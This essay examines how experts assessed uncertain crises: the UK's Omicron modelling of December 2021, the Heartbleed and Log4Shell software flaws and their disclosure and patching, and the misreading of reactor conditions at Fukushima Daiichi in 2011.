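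This was a good reason not to adopt the South African figure, but a weaker reason to set the evidence aside. Nyberg and colleagues later found a reduction in admissions in England that was large, but clearly smaller than 80%. SPI-M-O's statement of 15 December said there were "no indications of reduced severity", citing British surveillance reports. Yet three paragraphs later it mentioned one such indication, the shorter hospital stays in South Africa. According to Keeling and Dyson, SAGE eventually considered the linkage study, alongside Report 50, at its meeting on 23 December.

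### The scenarios and the actual peak

The dispute became public because of a table in the 15 December statement. The table gave a peak of 3,000 to 10,000 hospital admissions and 600 to 6,000 deaths a day if England kept only Plan B, the fairly light restrictions then in force. The government kept Plan B and added nothing. *Combining models to generate consensus medium-term projections of hospital admissions* gives the actual peaks, averaged over seven days, as 2,040 admissions on 1 January and 253 deaths on 19 January. Other researchers put the peak in deaths at 202. Both figures for deaths are less than half the bottom of the table's range.

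The same statement contained a much better forecast. SPI-M-O thought it highly likely that England would have between 1,000 and 2,000 hospital admissions a day by the end of the year, and the actual number was about 2,000. The forecast covered only two weeks and mostly concerned people who had already caught the virus or were about to, so it depended mainly on the growth rate, which the modelers could measure. The height of the peak depended on nearly all the factors they couldn't measure.

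Severity, one of these unknowns, does not explain the whole error. SPI-M-O's chairs reported on 19 December that even if Omicron were 20% as severe as Delta, Warwick's model produced a peak of 3,000 to 9,000 admissions without further measures. The team had also assumed that people would not voluntarily become more cautious. Keeling and Dyson, assessing Warwick's own work, concluded that behavior had been the hardest part to predict and that people had become considerably more careful during December.

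Case data also support this. Paton and colleagues found that the rate at which Omicron was replacing Delta roughly halved between 14 and 15 December, at the same time in every region. Omicron was at very different stages in different regions, so the slowdown probably didn't have a biological cause. By Christmas Eve, probable Omicron cases were doubling only every two weeks. Paton and colleagues think people may have changed their behavior in response to official messages or policies. If so, the warnings helped to prevent the wave they described, though nobody has been able to measure how much they helped.

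### Forecasts or scenarios?

In December, before the Omicron wave peaked, Fraser Nelson, the editor of *The Spectator*, pointed to a JP Morgan analysis that had changed one assumption, severity, to match the South African data and found that England could manage without further restrictions. He asked Graham Medley of LSHTM, who co-chaired SPI-M-O, why the modelers had not shown ministers such a scenario. Medley replied, "What would be the point of that?", as quoted in City A.M.'s *Modellers exclude South Africa data indicating Omicron is milder than Delta variant*. He argued that best-case scenarios do not inform a decision.

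His answer made the modeling sound more one-sided than it was. The table of 15 December already drew on Warwick scenarios in which Omicron was 20% to 50% as severe as Delta, according to the annex to the 19 December statement. But his answer is hard to defend as a principle, because a minister choosing between closing businesses and leaving them open needs to know if there is a realistic chance that closing them is unnecessary.

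In the most detailed criticism, *The need for methodological pluralism in epidemiological modelling* (2024), Streicher, Broadbent and Hellewell blamed SAGE's reliance on two models of the same type, both of which simulated how the virus passes through a population. They wanted SAGE to also use simpler descriptive models, which extend current trends or adapt what has happened elsewhere. Streicher had published such a model on 19 December 2021. He took the peak in deaths in Gauteng, adjusted it for unrecorded deaths and population differences, and arrived at a worst case equivalent to 295 deaths a day in England. This was impressively close to the outcome, but it is a single success that he selected afterwards, and others who tried the same method may have missed.

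Streicher and colleagues also contrast SAGE with South Africa's own modeling consortium, which had far fewer resources. After some poor early forecasts, the consortium chose to monitor the second wave rather than project it. By the third wave it was using simulations for the longer term and descriptive models for the short term, and Streicher and colleagues say the consortium judged the Omicron wave correctly. The lesson about checking one method against another seems sound, but the comparison is unfair to the British, because the South Africans were forecasting for the country the data came from and didn't have to judge whether the results would apply elsewhere.

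One of their arguments is overstated. They divide the table's highest figure for deaths, 6,000, by its highest figure for admissions, 10,000, and object that nowhere near 60% of hospital patients had died in any recent wave. But SPI-M-O had stated that its ranges combined different scenarios, so the two maximums may not come from the same one. The lowest figures give a ratio of 20%, which was still above the 16% of the Delta wave and twice the 10% that England later saw.

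The modelers mainly defended themselves by saying they had made no forecast. SPI-M-O had labeled the table "not forecasts or predictions", and its chairs wrote that they could not assign probabilities to the outcomes. John Edmunds of LSHTM complained in *Attacks Against Covid Modellers Undermine Future Pandemic Response* that newspapers stress the worst case. The article mentions other scenarios with up to 400 deaths and just under 3,000 admissions a day. The Institute for Government's *New approach needed to avoid Covid data disputes and modelling misunderstanding* agreed that the press, and sometimes government spokespeople, had presented worst cases as predictions.

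This argument works well for the 6,000 deaths at the top of the range, which nobody had called likely, but it is less convincing for the 600 at the bottom. Streicher and colleagues argue that a scenario becomes a forecast once its conditions are met, and that this happened when the government left Plan B unchanged. The conditions were only partly met, because the models also assumed that people would not change their behavior voluntarily. But SPI-M-O went beyond describing possibilities when it wrote that preventing such a wave would require stricter measures before the new year. Officials who read that would reasonably have expected at least the bottom of the range.

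### Grading each property separately

On 22 December, the day of Report 50, the UK Health Security Agency published a much clearer summary of what was known. In its *Risk assessment for SARS-CoV-2 variant* (2021), the agency gave Omicron four separate ratings and stated its confidence in each. The last column of the table adds what later studies found.

| Property | Rating | Confidence | Assessment on 22 December | Later evidence |
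|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth advantage | Red | High | Outgrowing Delta and already dominant in England | Omicron had almost entirely replaced Delta by early January |
| Transmissibility | Amber | Low | At least equal to Delta's, but hard to separate from other causes of growth | Still hard to separate; Omicron replaced Delta 16% faster among people with two or more doses, so escape was part of the cause |
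| Immune escape | Red | High | Laboratory tests, vaccine data and reinfections all agree | Confirmed, with much better protection against severe disease than against infection |
| Severity | Green | Low | Lower risk of hospital treatment; no data on deaths or on severity in hospital | Risk of admission 59% lower and risk of death 69% lower |

All four assessments held up. The agency rated growth and transmissibility in separate rows, so it could say it was sure that Omicron was spreading faster than Delta while admitting that it didn't know why. It also made clear that its "green" rating for severity rested on small numbers of patients, few of them old, and that nobody yet knew how many would die.

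A busy official might still notice the green color and overlook the word "low" beside it. The agency guarded against this by warning in the same row that even a milder virus could send very large numbers of people to hospital if it spread this quickly.

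## Heartbleed and Log4Shell: a flaw understood in days can take months to locate

Virologists could not tell from Omicron's genome how ill the variant would make people. Software flaws are usually easier to assess at first, because engineers can read the faulty code, run it on their own machines and see what an attacker would gain. Heartbleed (April 2014) and Log4Shell (December 2021), two of the best-known flaws, were in free programs that much of the internet relied on. Engineers understood the basic mistake behind each almost at once.

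Two days after Heartbleed was announced, researchers had a good estimate of how many web servers were still exposed, because they could test them over the internet. Nobody has produced a comparable count for Log4Shell, and developers still downloaded vulnerable copies of Log4j about 40 million times in 2025.

### Heartbleed: a message with a false length

A browser and a website whose address begins with HTTPS encrypt what they send each other. Many servers do this with OpenSSL, a free library of code that other programs can use. A version released in March 2012 added a feature called a heartbeat, which lets one computer check that the other is still connected. The first computer sends a short message and a number giving the message's length, and the other computer sends the message back.

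OpenSSL did not compare a message's stated length with its real length. If the stated length was too great, the server returned the message followed by whatever lay next to it in working memory, up to about 64 kilobytes, which could include another visitor's password. The fix was a simple check that discards such messages.

*The Matter of Heartbleed*, published by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues in November 2014, traced how news of the flaw spread. Neel Mehta of Google found the flaw in March, and Google repaired its own servers before telling the OpenSSL team on 1 April. A security company called Codenomicon found it independently the next day. When the OpenSSL team learned that two groups had found the flaw, it decided to publish a fix, which it released on 7 April. Several major operating system suppliers first heard of the flaw that day, two years after it had entered the software.

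### Counting servers from outside

OpenSSL runs at the edge of a system, where it has to respond to any computer that connects, so researchers could test servers all over the internet with one standard message. The first large test, 22 hours after the announcement, covered the 10,000 most popular websites. Of the 4,317 that used HTTPS, 630 (about 15%) were still vulnerable.

Durumeric and his colleagues at the University of Michigan began their own scans a day later. To avoid taking anyone's data, they sent an empty heartbeat message, which repaired servers ignored and vulnerable ones answered with a little random padding. They tested the million most popular sites and a random 1% of all public internet addresses. On 9 April, 11% of the popular HTTPS sites were vulnerable, as were 5.9% of HTTPS servers in general, or about 2.0 million machines worldwide.

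An independent check on that figure soon followed. According to Kudelski Security's *Heartbleed lets patch the internet* (2014), the company scanned every public address on four consecutive days and found 1.76 million vulnerable servers on 10 April and 1.47 million on 13 April. These counts agree well with the earlier figure, given that servers were being repaired all the time.

The Michigan count was a little low because of a bug in the scanner. When a test timed out, the scanner recorded the server as safe instead of untested. The team later estimated that the bug had caused it to miss between 6.5% and 10.5% of vulnerable servers. The count also covered only web servers, although OpenSSL protected mail servers and other systems too.

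It was harder to establish how many sites had been vulnerable before the announcement, because many had made repairs before anyone scanned them. Durumeric and colleagues could only estimate a range, from about 24% to 55% of HTTPS sites in the top million. On 9 April, 60% of these sites supported the heartbeat feature, and 91% of those ran web server software known to be affected. The upper figure assumes that all of the sites in this last group had once been vulnerable. The lower figure comes from older survey data, in which 32.6% of sites supported newer encryption standards that had arrived in the same version of OpenSSL as the flaw, and 72.7% of those ran affected server software.

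Codenomicon had initially suggested 66%, the combined market share of the two main web servers that used OpenSSL. That figure did not exclude sites with older, safe versions. It was a reasonable guess without measurements, but it was above the top of the later range.

At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites had been vulnerable, and all of them had fixed the flaw within two days. Patching elsewhere slowed sharply after about two weeks, and in early June 3.1% of HTTPS sites in the top million were still vulnerable. Printers, firewalls and security cameras also had the flaw, and their owners often had no way to update them.

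The Michigan team and its partners used the scans to test whether warning operators led to more repairs. Three weeks after the announcement, they wrote to half of the network operators who still had vulnerable servers and left the other half until later. After eight days, 39.5% of the operators they had written to had begun repairs, compared with 26.8% of the rest. All seventeen operators who answered a short survey had already known about Heartbleed and done something about it. They usually said that the machines still vulnerable were controlled by someone else or had been missed by their own checks. The sample is small, but some owners had lost track of their own equipment even though the flaw was famous and easy to test for.

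### Could attackers steal the keys?

Heartbleed could expose passwords, but the worst fear was that it also exposed private keys. A site proves its identity with its private key, a secret number, so anyone who steals the key can impersonate the site. If keys were leaking, almost every affected site would have to replace its key and cancel the old certificate, the digital document that links the key to the site. The system for canceling certificates could barely handle that many requests.

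Some experts thought the keys were fairly safe. Errata Security (2014) argued on 9 April that a server soon overwrites old data in its memory, so an attacker would mostly get recent data, such as passwords, and was unlikely to get the key. On 11 April, *Answering the Critical Question* (2014), a post by Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites, reached much the same conclusion. Cloudflare's engineers had attacked their own test server and searched gigabytes of stolen memory without finding a key. The server also stored its key in a part of memory that the flaw did not seem to reach. For most servers running Nginx, the software Cloudflare used, they thought stealing a key was "at least extremely hard and, likely, impossible".

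Cloudflare then invited the public to prove it wrong by setting up a vulnerable website and challenging anyone to steal the site's key. Fedor Indutny, a software engineer, did so about nine hours later. Ilkka Mattila of Finland's national cyber security center succeeded 50 minutes after him, according to the times in Sullivan's *The Results of the CloudFlare Challenge*. Indutny had sent at least 2.5 million requests, but Mattila needed only about 100,000. Cloudflare added a correction to the top of its post and advised everyone to replace their keys.

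In a later post, Cloudflare explained what had gone wrong. A server leaves fragments of its key in other parts of memory as it handles visitors, and the more visitors it handles, the more likely a fragment is to end up where an attacker can read it. The company's test server had handled very little traffic, while the challenge site was busy, no doubt partly because so many people were attacking it. Cloudflare now thought that a determined attacker could get a key within two hours.

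The original tests were also probably shorter than the first post suggested. It was published 12 days after Cloudflare had repaired its servers, and said that engineers had spent much of that time testing. But according to the later post, Cloudflare didn't yet know which bug it had fixed when the flaw was announced publicly, and began investigating once it understood the flaw, which would leave about four days for testing.

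Cloudflare presented its view as a hypothesis and had already started replacing its customers' keys in case it was wrong, so the mistake did little harm. Other operators were less careful, even after the correction. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, only 10% replaced their certificates within the next month, and 14% of those that did kept the same key, which made the replacement useless.

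### Had anyone used it before?

The code containing Heartbleed had been in use for two years, and an attack left no obvious trace on the server. To find out whether anyone had exploited the flaw before April 2014, researchers needed full recordings of old network traffic, which few organizations keep. Durumeric and colleagues obtained some from three research networks in California and from a decoy server in Amazon's cloud. They found no attempt before the flaw was announced, and the first they found came 21 and a half hours afterward, from a computer at the University of Latvia.

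By the end of April they had recorded 5,948 attempts from 692 sources. Two-thirds came from two online services that check websites for the flaw, so the total is a poor measure of crime.

The recordings had large gaps. The longest series covered two months of 2012, two months of 2013 and the period from late January 2014. The recordings are good evidence that nobody was searching the whole internet for vulnerable servers during those months, but they would not have captured an attacker who had chosen a few targets elsewhere.

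Known victims after the announcement included the Canada Revenue Agency, which had to close its online tax services because of a breach. Police arrested a 19-year-old student, according to eWeek's *Heartbleed a Year Later*. In April 2014, the same writer had made a rough estimate that repairs would cost more than $500 million in total.

### Log4Shell: from a private email to a public alarm

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep logs, which are running records of what a program does. In 2013 an outside contributor proposed a feature that would let Log4j look up extra information, if necessary from another computer, while it wrote a log entry. The volunteers who maintained the library accepted it. From then on, Log4j treated certain text in log entries as instructions.

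This was dangerous because programs often log text from strangers, such as the name someone types into a login page. Attackers who got the right text into a log could make the program load and run code from a computer they controlled. Heartbleed let attackers read part of a server's memory, while Log4Shell could give them control of the whole machine.

The fullest account of what followed is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022). The US government set up the Board, a panel of officials and private-sector experts, to investigate major cyber incidents, and Log4j was its first case.

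On 24 November 2021, a security engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba emailed the Apache Software Foundation, the nonprofit that supports Log4j. The engineer described the flaw, pointed to the faulty code and included a working demonstration, so Apache had an explanation of the mechanism on the first day. Christian Grobmeier, one of the maintainers, recalled in The Record's *The Apache Log4j team talks about the Log4Shell patching process* that some of the developers recognized a security bug but did not at first see how big it was.

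Log4j's volunteers work in public, so anyone could watch them prepare the fix. They were reviewing code for it by 29 November, added it to the library on 5 December and posted a test version the next day. They did not issue a warning. On 9 December, the Alibaba engineer told them that people were discussing the flaw on WeChat, where a Chinese security company had posted a partly redacted picture of an attack. The Board thought the company might have worked out the attack from the test version, but could not confirm this.

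Reports of real attacks appeared on Twitter, and Apache rushed out the official fix on 10 December. For about a day, Log4Shell was a publicly known zero-day, a flaw that attackers can use before a fix is available. It may have been a zero-day for slightly longer, because a technology company had seen someone using the flaw on 1 and 2 December, though it thought this was probably a test of the engineer's demonstration. The Board, which also examined classified information, found no other sign of use before 9 December.

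Analysts at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology rated Log4Shell 10.0 out of 10 on the standard severity scale. An attack was simple and required no password and no click from the victim. The rating has not changed since. It describes what an attacker can do to a vulnerable system, but a hospital or a bank still had to find out whether it had one.

### Four updates in 18 days

The first fix turned out to be incomplete, and Apache released three more updates before the end of the year.

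| Log4j version | Date in December 2021 | Problem it fixed | Severity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | 10th | The original flaw | 10.0 |
| 2.16.0 | 13th | A gap in the first fix, under some unusual settings | 3.7, raised to 9.0 on the 17th |
| 2.17.0 | 18th | A way to crash a program | 7.5 at first, later 5.9 |
| 2.17.1 | 28th | Running code, if the attacker can already change Log4j's settings | 6.6 |

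The second flaw was seriously misjudged. *Apache Log4j CVEs*, a statement from the Apache Software Foundation soon after the release of version 2.16.0, described it only as a way to stop a program from working. Other researchers then found that, in some circumstances, an attacker could use it to run code. Its severity score rose from 3.7 to 9.0 on 17 December, according to *Security Advisory 2021-067* (2021) from CERT-EU, the cybersecurity team for the European Union's institutions. An overworked company that had installed the first update but postponed the second because of the low score now needed to install it urgently.

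The Apache Software Foundation also changed its emergency advice. It had suggested that organizations unable to update immediately switch off the look-up feature in Log4j's settings. Its *Apache Log4j Security Vulnerabilities* now lists that advice as discredited because some routes for an attack remained open. CERT-EU had passed on the same advice and had to withdraw it, and it revised its advisory seven times between 10 and 18 December.

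Grobmeier attributed the string of updates to the many people who had suddenly started reading the code, and said some of what they found was unrelated to the original flaw. This is plausible. Something similar happened at Cloudflare, where a small team looked for the worst an attacker could do but stopped too early, and a much larger group found more within days.

### Why nobody could count the copies

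A Heartbleed scan worked because the faulty code itself replied to the researchers' message. Log4j does not normally exchange messages with outside computers. Text sent to a website may pass through several programs before one of them logs it, if any does, and an outside scanner can't see which of them use Log4j. External scans did find some vulnerable systems, but a system that showed no reaction might be safe or might have a vulnerable copy that the test had not reached.

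There was also no list of users to consult, because anyone can download Log4j for free and Apache doesn't keep track of who uses it. Many organizations had it without knowing, because programmers build software out of other people's packages, which in turn contain further packages. A payroll program might use a package for producing reports, which uses another for reading databases, which uses Log4j. The company that wrote the payroll program may never have heard of Log4j.

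Google (2021) reported on 16 December that 35,863 packages in Maven Central, the main public collection of Java packages, depended on the affected Log4j code. That was more than 8% of the collection, compared with an average of 2% for a publicly reported flaw. Only about 7,000 of the affected packages used Log4j directly. In more than 80%, it was at least two steps down the chain of dependencies, and in most it was five steps down.

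Three days later, a week and a half after disclosure, Google cut its count by about half, to just over 17,000 packages, or 4%. The original figure had been the most careful public count available. But the official description of the flaw had named two parts of Log4j without making clear that only one was vulnerable, so Google had counted every package that used either.

Even the corrected figure does not measure how many computers were at risk. A package may run on a million machines or on none, and Maven Central leaves out commercial products and companies' in-house programs. The Board gave only a rough estimate of hundreds of millions of potentially affected devices.

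Long chains also slow down repairs. A Java package usually specifies the exact version of each package it needs, so developers have to update one step at a time, starting at the bottom of the chain. Within a week, developers had fixed about 13% of the packages on Google's original list. Google considered this an enormous effort but still expected the rest to take years. It also found that fewer than half of the packages affected by earlier critical flaws in Maven Central had ever been fixed.

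Companies and government departments therefore had to search their own systems. On 13 December the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) started a public list of products known to contain the flaw, and outside researchers contributed to it. One US cabinet department told the Board that it had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks, or about a year of full-time work for 16 people. The few organizations that already had a good inventory of their software did best.

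A software bill of materials, which lists all the components in a program, was supposed to make such flaws easier to locate. In principle, an organization could search its lists for Log4j. The Board spoke to groups representing organizations that used these lists, but none reported finding a vulnerable copy that way, partly because the lists came in inconsistent formats and often omitted version numbers.

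Meanwhile, many developers were still installing the flawed code. Soon after Google's correction, Brian Fox told Cybersecurity Dive that more than 40% of Log4j downloads from Maven Central were of vulnerable versions. Fox, then chief technology officer of Sonatype, which runs Maven Central, thought many companies were still trying to work out what their own applications contained.

### Less damage than experts expected

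On 13 December Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, told industry leaders that Log4Shell was "one of the most serious I've seen in my entire career". The security company Check Point called the potential for damage "incalculable", as quoted in ITPro's *A concerning number of Log4j downloads are still vulnerable four years on*. By the fifth day, Cloudflare was seeing 400 attack attempts a second.

Seven months later, the Board was somewhat surprised by how little serious harm it could document. It knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure that had used Log4j, and attackers had generally exploited the flaw less than many experts had predicted.

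Security companies reported criminals using Log4Shell to install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until they pay, and to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers. Hackers working for governments used it too. But the huge numbers from the first week are poor evidence of harm, because they counted attempts rather than successful break-ins, and many of the attempts came from researchers looking for vulnerable systems. Companies disagreed on the proportions. Akamai attributed about 57% of the activity it saw that week to known malicious sources, while another company attributed a large volume of early attempts to security firms and researchers.

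The Board also acknowledged that its finding was weak because there was no authoritative source on the exploitation of Log4j. Many organizations did not collect this information, and most of those that did were not required to share it. Quiet break-ins by spies were especially unlikely to be counted. The conclusion that there was less damage than expected is probably right about spectacular attacks, which are hard to hide, but much less certain about theft of information.

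If the damage was low, one explanation is that the response worked. Thousands of specialists gave up their weekends and then their holidays, and on 17 December CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to deal with the flaw within two weeks. Defenders could prevent most of the harm without finding every copy, as long as they reached the important systems that attackers could get at most easily. Those systems were also the most likely to have someone looking after them. With Heartbleed, too, the hundred biggest sites were safe within two days, while obscure ones lagged for months.

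But patching is unlikely to be the whole explanation. When the Board finished its review in July 2022, many organizations had still not repaired all their copies, and the disaster had not happened. Some copies were probably never in much danger, since a program that contains Log4j may not log anything an outsider writes. Counts of packages or devices that contain the faulty code can therefore overstate the number of places where an attack would succeed.

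Separating the two explanations would require comparing break-ins at similar organizations that patched early and late, and nobody has the data for that. The Heartbleed experiment comes about as close as anyone has, but it measured how much a warning increased patching, not how many attacks the patching prevented. Britain's modelers had a similar difficulty with Omicron, when people became more cautious after hearing the forecasts.

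Easterly described the seriousness of the flaw, and its score of 10.0 supports her whether or not attackers took full advantage of it. Grobmeier disagreed with commentators who called it the worst bug ever, but whether it deserved that title is a matter of taste as much as evidence. Only those who predicted great damage were wrong, or at least unlucky. They had good information about how the flaw worked, much less about how many systems an attacker could really reach, and almost none about what attackers would choose to do.

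Acting on the worst case was still sensible, but organizations told the Board that the work on Log4j had delayed other important tasks, including fixing other flaws, and had left many security staff exhausted.

### Copies still in circulation

The Board called Log4Shell an "endemic vulnerability" and predicted that vulnerable copies would remain in use for many years, perhaps a decade or longer. This looks right so far. According to Sonatype's *Exploring Unnecessary Risk*, developers downloaded Log4j nearly 300 million times in 2025, and about 13% of those downloads, or 40 million (later revised to 42 million), still had the flaw. In the ten countries that ITPro lists, the vulnerable share ranged from 8% to 29% and was highest in India.

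The 40 million downloads could come from a far smaller number of programs, because companies' automated systems often download the same package each time they rebuild a program. Some of those programs may never be reachable from the internet. Sonatype also sells tools for managing this kind of risk. The trend is probably more reliable than the total, and the vulnerable share of downloads has fallen from over 40% in December 2021 to 13%. But safe versions had been available for about four years by 2025, and anyone still downloading the old ones had either not noticed or not found the time to change.

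Java4Shell, a flaw in Java itself, now raises the same problem. *A vulnpocalypse bug worthy of attention* (Otto, 2026) reports that researchers found the flaw with the help of AI, that it could let an attacker take over a server, and that Oracle released a fix on 17 November 2026. Two days later there were attempted attacks but no confirmed successes, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*. On 30 November, CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026) still reported no mass exploitation and described the flaw as much harder to use in practice than in theory. Updating a server's main copy of Java is not enough, because many products come with their own copy, which also needs the fix.

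## Fukushima Daiichi: judging the reactor cores without instruments

An earthquake and tsunami on 11 March 2011 knocked out the cooling of three reactors, Units 1, 2 and 3, at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant, and fuel melted in all three over the next four days. Engineers knew the design thoroughly, and the oldest reactor had been running for 40 years, but nobody could look inside the damaged reactors, whereas engineers could study Heartbleed and Log4Shell by running the faulty code on their own machines. The operator, Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), did not say plainly until May that fuel had melted in all three reactors.

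Part of the delay was honest error, as TEPCO's engineers badly misjudged Unit 1 on the first night. But the company also kept quiet about things it knew or strongly suspected, and it took an outside review in 2016 to establish how deliberate this had become.

### Heat after shutdown

Control rods stop a reactor's chain reaction within seconds, and they did so at Fukushima when the earthquake struck at 14:46. The fuel still produces heat because it contains radioactive fragments of split atoms that keep decaying. This decay heat is greatest just after shutdown, and water has to carry it away.

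If the cooling stops, the water around the fuel boils off and exposes the tops of the fuel rods to steam, which cools them poorly. The rods are thin zirconium tubes packed with uranium pellets. Hot zirconium reacts with steam, producing more heat and hydrogen, an explosive gas. Eventually the fuel melts and slumps to the bottom of the reactor vessel, and it may melt through into the containment, the larger steel vessel around it.

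Engineers can estimate how long this will take if they know when the cooling stopped. At about 21:15 on 11 March, TEPCO notified the authorities that the water in Unit 2 would fall to the top of the fuel at about 21:40. It expected core damage from 22:20 and reactor vessel damage at about 23:50. TEPCO did not publish this forecast at the time, but included it in a later chronology, *Content of our announcement / notification at the initial stage of accident* (2012).

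The forecast was for the wrong reactor, Unit 2, where a pump driven by the reactor's own steam kept working for almost three days. Cooling had stopped at Unit 1, but TEPCO wrote only that it was still evaluating the situation there. The *Special Report on the Nuclear Accident at the Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2011) by INPO, an American nuclear industry body, gives later calculations that the water in Unit 1 may have dropped below the top of the fuel by about 17:45 and that damage may have begun an hour and a half later. TEPCO's engineers understood the physics but didn't know which cooling systems were working.

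### A dark control room

The tsunami was up to 15 meters high, and Units 1 to 4 stood 10 meters above sea level. The water flooded generators and electrical panels, and Units 1 and 2 lost even the battery power that ran their instruments. The displays went out one by one as operators tried to read them, according to TEPCO's *List of Documents concerning the Response Status at Fukushima Daiichi Nuclear Power Station* (2012). At 16:36 TEPCO declared an emergency at the two reactors because nobody could tell how much water they held or whether more was going in.

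Unit 1 depended mainly on its isolation condenser for cooling. The condenser takes steam from the reactor, turns it back into water in pipes cooled by a tank of water, and returns it to the reactor. It needs no pump, but its valves have to be open. Operators had been opening and closing one valve to control the pressure, and had just closed it when the flood came. The loss of power then triggered a safety signal meant for burst pipes, and that signal shut the other valves too. TEPCO's *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Investigation Report* (2011) concluded that the condenser had lost almost all its function when the tsunami arrived.

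Staff at the plant's emergency center, in another building, thought the condenser was running. Some power came back in the evening, and at 18:18 operators opened two of the valves and saw a little steam, a sign that the condenser was working. The steam soon stopped. Fearing that the tank had run dry, the operators closed a valve again at 18:25, but staff at the emergency center did not learn of this. The center had lost its automatic feed of plant data and most of its telephone links to the control room.

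When TEPCO inspected the two tanks of Unit 1's isolation condenser in October 2011, they were still 65% and 85% full, according to its *Evaluation of operating conditions of Isolation Condenser, Unit1* (2011). The normal level is about 80%, so the condenser had boiled off very little water and removed very little heat.

### A gauge that read too high

Workers collected car batteries and wired them to the instruments. At 21:19 they got a reading for Unit 1 that put the water 20 centimeters above the top of the fuel. The reading was wrong, but it supported the emergency center's mistaken belief that the condenser had been running since 18:18, because the center would have expected about that level if it had.

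The gauge infers the water level by comparing the pressure of the water in the reactor with the pressure in a side pipe, the reference leg, which should always be full, according to the government Investigation Committee's *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*. The water in the reactor normally stands lower than the water in the reference leg, so it exerts less pressure. The smaller the difference, the higher the level the gauge displays.

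In the hot containment, water in the reference leg probably boiled away. That reduced the pressure on that side, so the pressure difference shrank and the gauge showed more water than there was, with the error growing as conditions got worse. Unit 1's gauge covered 8 meters of water level with a pressure range of 77.5 kilopascals, or about 9.7 per meter, close to the 9.8 that a meter of ordinary water exerts. Each meter of water lost from the reference leg would therefore have made the reading about a meter too high.

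There were signs that the water gauges were wrong. By 02:30 on 12 March, Unit 1's two gauges showed water 130 and 53 centimeters above the fuel. Both levels were higher than the previous evening's reading, although TEPCO later estimated that no water had entered the reactor since the tsunami. On the evening of 12 March, a reporter asked TEPCO whether the gauge was broken, since it had shown the same level for hours. TEPCO replied that it was watching two gauges, but both worked on the same principle and could fail in the same way. On 13 March, another reporter asked why so much seawater had failed to cover the fuel, and a TEPCO director acknowledged that the gauges might be inaccurate.

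### Better evidence outside the reactor

Meanwhile, radiation readings were a better guide to the state of Unit 1. At 21:51 on the first night, a worker who had entered the reactor building to check water levels turned back because his dosimeter reading was rising too fast. An hour later, measurements outside the doors suggested a dose rate of about 300 millisieverts an hour inside. In 20 minutes, a worker there would receive 100 millisieverts, the dose at which operators turned back the next day. The plant's superintendent banned entry and began to doubt that the condenser was working. Just before midnight, workers connected a generator to a pressure gauge and found that the containment was above its design pressure.

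By the next morning, monitors had detected cesium at the edge of the site. Cesium forms inside nuclear fuel, so finding it outdoors meant some fuel rods had failed. At 15:36, a hydrogen explosion destroyed the upper part of Unit 1's building. Engineers had worried about hydrogen inside the containment but had not expected it to collect in the surrounding building.

At about 14:00 on 12 March, before the explosion, Japan's regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), correctly told reporters that a core melt was possible and probably under way. It based this on the radiation readings, the hours without power, the likely failure of the condenser and a water level that even the faulty gauge now showed below the top of the fuel. If anything, NISA was too cautious, because almost all of Unit 1's fuel had melted and fallen to the bottom of the vessel about 15 hours after the earthquake,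 or around 06:00 that morning, according to Power Magazine's *TEPCO*.

### Three accounts of the same days

The table sets later estimates of what happened in the reactors beside public statements from the time.

| Date in 2011 | Later estimates | Regulator and government | TEPCO in public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11 March | Unit 1's fuel uncovered from about 17:45 and damaged from about 19:15 | NISA: Unit 2's water level is stable | The condenser is cooling Unit 1, and pumps are supplying Units 2 and 3 |
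| 12 March | Most of Unit 1's fuel at the bottom of its vessel by about 06:00 | NISA at 14:00: melting is probably under way; at 21:30: damage is likely, but details are unknown | There may be a little damage at the top of Unit 1's fuel |
| 13 March | Unit 3's fuel uncovered from about 04:00 | Prime minister's office: melting in Unit 1 is very probable. NISA: the core is damaged, but it may not have melted | Water is not covering the fuel in Units 1 and 3 |
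| 14 March | Unit 2's fuel uncovered from about 16:30 | NISA officials contradict one another about a meltdown | At noon: melting is possible. In the evening: the fuel is damaged, but its condition is unclear |
| 15 March | Serious damage in all three | | "Core damage" of 70%, 30% and 25% in Units 1, 2 and 3 |
| 20 April | | NISA now prefers "melting of fuel pellets" | Some pellets have probably melted, but this is unconfirmed |
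| 12–24 May | Simulations show extensive melting | NISA checks TEPCO's results and publishes its own on 6 June | Much of the fuel in all three reactors has melted |

The official account became vaguer after the afternoon of 12 March, even though the evidence of melting was getting stronger. By that evening, NISA was speaking of damage instead of melting. On the 14th, its executives said a meltdown was possible in Units 1 and 3, but a staff member at the same press conference then said the situation had definitely not reached that point.

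Koichiro Nakamura, the NISA spokesman who had spoken of a meltdown, soon stopped giving press conferences. Penney (2011), in *Unease or Untruth?*, relays a claim by the Japanese magazine *Shukan Post* that Prime Minister Naoto Kan and his chief cabinet secretary, Yukio Edano, removed him for "making the public feel uneasy". The government's investigation, as TEPCO's chronology summarizes it, found that Kan's office had asked NISA to share its announcements in advance. Ministers are unlikely to have banned all talk of melting, because a government spokesman called a partial meltdown "highly possible" the next day, as Fujita, Tanglao and Hopper (2011) reported in *Japan Earthquake*.

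Outside specialists were also slow to see how badly the cores were damaged. *Natural disasters lead to nuclear emergency at Japan's Fukushima Daiichi*, an article in the trade magazine Nuclear News, drew on Japanese experts and information up to 24 March. It described fuel damage and "possibly some melting" in Unit 1, where most of the core had probably melted 12 days earlier.

### Ignorance and silence

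On 14 March, TEPCO's private and public assessments differed clearly. Unit 2's pump had finally failed, and at about 19:21 staff at the plant told headquarters by video link that they estimated the water had fallen to the top of the fuel at 16:16 and exposed all of it by 18:16. The first time differs from the later estimate by only about a quarter of an hour, so the engineers could estimate the water level well once they knew that cooling had stopped. TEPCO's vice president, Sakae Muto, replied that the core would melt within two hours of losing its water. At a press conference that began at 20:40, after those two hours had passed, he said it was impossible to state clearly what condition the fuel was in.

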